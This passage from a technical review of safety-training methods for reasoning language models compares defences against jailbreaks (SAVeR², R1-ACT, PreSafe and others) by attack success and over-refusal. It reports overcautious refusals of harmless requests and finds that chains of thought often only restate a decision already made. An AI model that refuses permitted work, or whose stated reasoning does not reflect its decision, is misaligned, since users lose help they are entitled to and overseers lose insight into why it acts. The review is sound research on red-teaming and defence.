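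Rewarding consistency doesn't by itself make a model safe, since a model that plans to help with a harmful request and then helps is consistent. The reward is useful in combination with the others. Suppose each grade is 0 or 1, and compare two harmful responses. Response A objects in its thinking and then complies, while response B complies without raising any concern. Without the consistency reward, A earns 1 for its reasoning and B earns 0. If every attempt at a prompt ends in compliance, training would then favour A and teach the model to object and help anyway. With the consistency reward, B also earns 1, which removes this incentive. A response that objects and refuses can earn all 4 points.

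To protect reasoning ability, Sun and colleagues train on mathematics, code and other problems at the same time and compare the two training signals. If g_s is the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning, and they point in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part of g_s:

g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

With g_s = (3, −2) and g_r = (0, 4), the product g_s · g_r is −8, and the corrected gradient is (3, 0).

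SAVeR² training raised R1-7B's share of safe responses from 52.1% to 99.0% on StrongREJECT and from 53.2% to 98.4% on WildJailbreak. Beyond Safe Answers is more relevant here because it grades the thinking as well as the answer. On that test, the original R1-7B gave safe answers 71.8% of the time, but its thinking passed only 24.6% of the time. After SAVeR² training, its answers were safe 98.9% of the time and its thinking passed 77.9% of the time. (The paper's combined score implies about 72% for the thinking, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.) Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward produced safe answers just as often, at 98.8%, but the thinking passed only 27.3% of the time, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse without learning to reason about why.

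When Sun and colleagues removed the consistency reward, the combined score on this test fell from 78.0 to 47.9, and the share of safe responses on the other two tests fell by 5 to 7 points. Removing either of the first two rewards lowered the combined score by a similar amount, so the consistency reward is one of several the method needs. SAVeR² also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, raising the share of acceptable thinking from 38.0% to 73.0%. On the 1.5B model, that share reached only 30.6%.

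Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability. R1-7B's mathematics scores held up, but it solved about 56 of 166 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, down from 66. Without the gradient correction it solved 54, so the correction made little difference on this test.

The model with the main safety results also refuses far too many harmless prompts. The next table shows the share of harmless prompts that versions of R1-7B refused on three tests, followed by the share of their WildJailbreak responses that were safe.

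| Training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 8 | 53.2 |
| SafeChain | 0 | 0 | 6 | 58.8 |
| STAR-1 | 30 | 24 | 51 | 89.6 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61 | 44 | 89 | 98.2 |
| SAVeR² | 42 | 36 | 65 | 98.4 |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 10 | 18 | 39 | 95.6 |

The version in the last row also trained on harmless prompts that look dangerous. It was rewarded for concluding in its thinking that the request was fine and then answering it. This lowered safety on WildJailbreak by under 3 points and removed about half of the needless refusals. If we pair WildJailbreak with XSTest, d′ is 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 for SAVeR² and 3.0 for the version trained with harmless prompts, so this version is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It still refuses 39% of the FalseReject prompts, even though they come from the same collection as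 its harmless training data.

People agreed with GPT-4o's consistency grades 91% of the time, so the reward seems to measure roughly what it should. SAVeR² resisted GCG, PAIR and a related automated attack in at least 96% of cases, but Sun and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew how they had trained the model. A high consistency score also doesn't show that the thinking controls the answer, because the model can get the reward either by changing its answer to fit an objection or by writing an objection to fit a refusal it was going to give anyway.

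## An independent test: does the reflection change the decision?

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's thinking determines its answer. They checked how early they could predict a model's decision and how often later thinking changed it. They also retested nine defences that other researchers had developed.

The test used four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B. The 2,500 harmful prompts were 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 prompts from Fortress. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections that measure needless refusals: the hard subset of OR-Bench, FalseReject and CoCoNot. Four guard models judged only the final answers.

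These prompts are much harder than the usual ones. With no defence, Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of AdvBench requests but 85.7% of WildJailbreak prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of the safe XSTest questions but 58.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues had each model respond once to every prompt and recorded whether it refused. They then trained a probe to predict refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the thinking, before the model had written anything about the request.

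They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a random prompt the model refused than to a random prompt it answered. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two prompts that the model refused, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three that it answered. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

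The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when tested on harmful and harmless prompts separately. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliance weighted equally. The first token alone predicted little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply over the last few positions.

This is better evidence than Yin and colleagues' probe, because a probe that detected only harmful subject matter would do badly on a set of prompts that are all harmful. But the hidden state may contain a description of the request, and the probe could predict the outcome from that if the model usually treats such requests the same way. The comparison with the first token doesn't test this, since a word like "Okay" carries almost no information about the prompt. A separate classifier that read only the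 prompt would be a better control. If it predicted the outcomes equally well, the probe's accuracy would show only that the models behave consistently.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision can be a good one, since many requests are clear enough to judge at once. But early decisions on these prompts were often wrong. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts.

### Answers after a fifth of the thinking

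To see how much the rest of the thinking matters, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the continuation variance is

4q(1 − q), averaged over the eight chains of thought.

If p is the fraction of the eight answers that are refusals, 4p(1 − p) is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. Suppose that six of a prompt's eight chains of thought lead to unanimous answers, one leads to seven refusals, and one leads to four refusals. The average is then (0.44 + 1)/8 = 0.18. If each answer were a coin toss, the expected average would be 0.875.

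The figure was already below 0.2 for all four models after the first 20% of the thinking, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the final outcome rarely changes after that point, and that the thinking mostly completes a decision the model has already made.

The measure can't fully support this, because it only compares answers from the same cut. Suppose a model helps in all eight answers when its thinking is cut off at 20%, but refuses in all eight after it finishes thinking. The variance is zero at both points, even though the thinking reversed the decision. Detecting such reversals would require comparing q at 20% with q at 100% for each prompt.

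A second experiment comes closer to this. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority decisions. The decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. When it changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly became more compliant, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Making the models think past their natural stopping point changed little.

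Thinking changed decisions in up to 30% of cases, but it didn't make the models better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

### Changes of stance in the thinking

A reasoning model's chain of thought often appears to include arguments both for and against complying with a request. To test whether these arguments affect the model's decision, Ri and colleagues took 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts and generated four chains of thought for each. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral.

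Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained a change of stance. For each change, Ri and colleagues truncated the chain of thought once before it and once after it, then sampled 100 final answers from each point. If 30 answers are refusals before the model raises an objection and 75 are refusals after it, the objection has raised the refusal rate by 45 percentage points, consistent with its wording. If the counts are 98 and 99, the objection has had no measurable effect.

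Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. A safety aha moment can therefore be just a comment on a decision that is already firm.

Of the few changes that did matter, between 87% and 98% pushed the answers towards the stance in the text. On GPT-OSS-20B, about 28% of changes had a significant effect, and roughly the same share came while the outcome was still undecided. Reflection may therefore matter fairly often when the outcome is undecided.

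The test probably misses some effects. With 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% would not normally be significant. An objection may also keep a refusal in place without raising the refusal rate, which could only be tested by removing the objection or replacing it with its opposite. Labelling errors could also hide effects by creating changes of stance that never happened. All three labelling models agreed on 64.4% of the sentences in a sample, although Ri and colleagues reduced the problem by using the majority label.

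### R1-ACT: a verdict before the solution

One of the nine retested defences, R1-ACT, makes the reflection explicit by training the model to write a verdict on every request. Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced it after finding that the R1 models could classify requests as harmful or harmless about as well as ordinary chat models. Simply asking R1-8B to judge each request before responding cut its compliance with harmful prompts from 82.7% to 51.0%.

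Each training example has three steps. The model restates the problem, assesses whether it is harmful in a sentence that begins "I think this instruction is", and then reasons towards a solution. For harmful requests, the third step is instead a fixed sentence to the effect that no further consideration is necessary. These examples contain no final answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 859 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Training an 8B model on them takes 90 minutes on one GPU.

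The original results were good on R1-8B. Compliance with harmful prompts fell from 79.4% to 9.8% on average over three tests, and the model still answered 88.0% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 78.0% after STAR-1. Without the 100 harmless examples, it answered only 25.2%. R1-7B did less well. It answered 69.6% of the safe questions and still complied with 31.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

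R1-ACT's failures show a drawback of deciding in one sentence. The 7B version judged a question about how to kill a Python process potentially harmful and refused it. Because the user mentioned educational purposes, it judged that a request about making a toxic gas was harmless, and addressed it. The verdict settled the answer in both cases, but the verdict was wrong. The tests by In and colleagues used fixed collections of prompts, without an attacker who knew about the verdict.

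### Nine defences on newer models

Ri and colleagues retested three defences that intervene while the model runs. Each table cell gives attack success, then over-refusal. Lower is better for both.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 | 70.6 / 21.2 |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
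| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| SAFEPATH's primer | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 30.7 / 49.1 |

On Olmo-3-7B, SafeRemind cut attack success from 70.6% to 32.5% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 44.9%. Over-refusal was worse on Phi-4-Reasoning, which refused about 70% of the harmless prompts and only about 67% of the harmful ones with any of the three defences. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B changed less.

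The other six defences train the model. STAR-1, SafeKey and R1-ACT fine-tune it on prepared reasoning. ThinkSafe fine-tunes the model on its own safe responses. RAPO uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the prompt, and STAIR trains the model to prefer the better of two reasoning paths that it finds by searching. The next table gives their results on three of the models.

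| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

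The most surprising results are on GPT-OSS-20B, where SafeKey raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.0% and STAR-1 had a similar effect. OpenAI had already trained this model with deliberative alignment. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning may have overwritten that training, which would also explain why the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless prompts.

No defence lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any model, and Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly move models along a trade-off between the two. This standard is strict, because a defence that makes a model refuse more will usually make it refuse a few more harmless prompts too. The d′ results are more mixed. On Olmo-3-7B, d′ rises from about 0.3 to 0.6 with SafeRemind and to 0.9 with RAPO, which cut attack success to 17.7% with 49.9% over-refusal. ThinkSafe raises d′ slightly on all three models in the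 second table. But on GPT-OSS-20B, it falls from about 0.8 to 0.3 with SafeKey and to zero with R1-ACT. Even the highest of these values are low, because many of the harmful prompts look innocent and the harmless ones look dangerous.

Ri and colleagues also repeated the sentence test with the three run-time defences and found fewer changes of stance in nearly every case. With SAFEPATH's primer, for example, Olmo-3-7B changed stance 61% less often, and changes that affected its answer fell by 85%. They interpret this as less deliberation. But a model that objects in its first sentence and then refuses has no need to change stance, so fewer changes don't by themselves mean worse judgement. The over-refusal figures are better evidence of a problem.

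After training with STAR-1 and SafeKey, the first-token probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, so the outcome became harder to predict before the models began thinking. That would presumably have been a good result for SafeKey if the models' decisions had also improved.

### How close the retest was to the original methods

The retest used the published SAFEPATH sentence, but its versions of PSR and SafeRemind differed from the originals. For PSR, Ri and colleagues had the model write up to eight tokens and searched them for an unsafe verdict, instead of comparing the probabilities of two words. They also allowed only four checks per prompt. If the checks ran every 32 tokens, they covered only the first 128 tokens of the thinking.

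The test's version of SafeRemind responds to a sudden drop in entropy at any token, while the original required low entropy at a line break. It can insert up to three reminders, compared with one in the original experiments. Its reminder also omits the list of prohibited content and contains only a question about whether the request might involve harmful content. The original could therefore perform better or worse than this version on these models.

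The three run-time defences also give suspiciously similar results. On Phi-4-Reasoning, their attack success rates are within 1.4 points of each other and their over-refusal rates within 1.5, even though PSR leaves no safety text in the thinking. The models may react the same way to any safety intervention, or something in the shared code may have made them refuse more. Running the same code with neutral text would distinguish between these explanations.

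Ri and colleagues mostly kept the training methods' original data and settings. The settings for SafeKey and R1-ACT came from experiments on R1 models, so they may not suit a model like GPT-OSS-20B, which was built and trained differently. The retest also used fixed prompts, so it didn't include an attacker who knew about any of the defences.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested several of the same methods. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak and the share of safe XSTest questions refused.

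| Defence | R1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 / 5.2 | 39.8 / 1.6 |
| SafeChain | 37.3 / 3.6 | 40.1 / 4.8 |
| SAFEPATH, inserted | 29.8 / 22.4 | 18.4 / 6.0 |
| SAFEPATH, trained | 0.8 / 74.8 | 14.7 / 9.2 |
| STAR-1 | 7.8 / 25.2 | 5.5 / 44.8 |

On R1-8B, d′ rises from 1.6 to 2.1 with SafeChain or STAR-1. On Qwen3-8B, it starts at 2.4 and no defence in the table raises it noticeably, while STAR-1 lowers it to 1.7. SafeChain also raises the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B on StrongREJECT from 5.8% to 38.3%. This supports Ri and colleagues' main finding and suggests a reason for it: training that improves a model with little safety training can damage one that already has more.

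### When the decision forms

Another limitation is that Ri and colleagues ran their main tests on models with at most 20 billion parameters. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) includes much larger ones. It compares reasoning models with related chat models in five families, scoring each model by its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its related chat model, by 0.17. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts but also 49% of harmless ones, and scored 0.36 below GPT-4.1 Mini.

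Most of these pairs differ in more than whether the model thinks first. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-235B, whose thinking and non-thinking versions share a base model. The thinking version scored 0.22 lower. 85% of its chains of thought covered both sides of the question, so a lack of visible deliberation doesn't explain the lower score. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) argues instead that reflection helps reasoning models move from unsafe states to safe ones, but its finding that these models are safer is based only on attack success.

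*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) is the closest challenge to Ri and colleagues. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave 1,946 prompts to four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain of thought. Answers from the same chain of thought varied much less than answers across all five. This suggests that the models hadn't fully decided before thinking, since otherwise the answer shouldn't depend on which chain of thought they wrote.

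Yamaguchi and colleagues then examined prompts on which the choice of chain of thought mattered most. On R1-8B, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model refused. In one case, two opening sentences meant almost the same thing, but one led to refusal in all 15 attempts and the other to compliance in nearly all 15. On GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that R1-8B's chain of thought helps it keep refusing when researchers alter its hidden states.

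These results conflict less with Ri and colleagues' than they first appear to. A probe can predict most outcomes from the first token and still fail on prompts where the model could go either way, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected such prompts. Low continuation variance after 20% of the thinking is also expected if the first sentence often decides the outcome. The studies differ mainly on how often the decision is still open when the thinking starts.

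Changing the start of the thinking can change the outcome. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues started R1-8B's thinking with a single safety-related token, and attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. SAFEPATH's eight-token primer lowered it to 10.5%. This fits SafeThink's finding that intervening in the first few steps is enough.

They then trained an artificial token, SafeToken, which they place at the end of the prompt. Training adjusts only the token's 4,096 numbers and leaves the rest of R1-8B unchanged. Attack success fell to 2.2% on StrongREJECT but only to 23.2% on WildJailbreak, and needless refusals on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. On Qwen3-8B, d′ fell slightly. They report no attack designed to defeat the token.

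### Training the decision before the thinking

If models largely decide before they think, one could train that early decision directly, as PreSafe does in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026). The paper starts from the same pattern as the ZeroThink results. WildJailbreak attacks on R1-7B succeeded 79.6% of the time with thinking and 24.8% without, but the model's AIME 2024 score was 50.0% with thinking and 19.3% without. PreSafe aims to make the model as safe as it is without thinking while keeping the reasoning ability it has with thinking.

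It first records which prompts a safer model refuses. For the main experiments, this was R1-7B without thinking, together with DeepSeek-V3. A small text classifier learns to predict these refusals, and then assigns each training prompt a refusal probability p′. The reasoning model gets a temporary linear head, which reads the average hidden state over the prompt and produces its own estimate p. The added loss is

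L_align = −[p′ ln p + (1 − p′) ln(1 − p)], averaged over the training prompts.

For a prompt with p′ = 0.9, the loss is 0.88 if the head estimates 0.4 and 0.33 if it estimates 0.9. The full loss is L_task + 0.5 L_align, where L_task trains the model to refuse harmful requests without any thinking and to reason as usual about harmless ones. PreSafe discards the classifier and the head after training, so they add no computation when the model runs.

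On R1-7B, attack success fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak, while the AIME score fell by four points. With L_task alone, attack success on WildJailbreak fell only to 53.6%, so L_align accounts for most of the improvement on jailbreaks. SafeKey's safety head, which also works on early hidden states, was likewise more effective than that method's other objective.

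Another experiment in the PreSafe paper supports the idea that the reasoning turns harmful early. Limiting the R1 models' thinking to as few as 32 tokens did little to reduce attack success on WildJailbreak. Attack success dropped sharply only when the thinking was extremely short or absent. A defence that relies on later reflection may therefore act too late to prevent most of the harm.

A model trained with PreSafe decides whether to refuse before it starts thinking and can't reconsider, so over-refusal is the main risk. The paper measures over-refusal on 500 everyday requests from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. R1-7B refused 11.4% of them after training, up from 4.0%, while Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 11.8% to 10.8%. Qwen3-8B's rate before PreSafe training is oddly high for everyday requests, so the judge may have counted other kinds of unhelpful answers as refusals. Few of these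 requests sound dangerous, and a model that decides before thinking may do worst on harmless requests that do. XSTest or FalseReject would test this. The attacks came from existing collections, and the paper reports none from an attacker who knew how PreSafe works.
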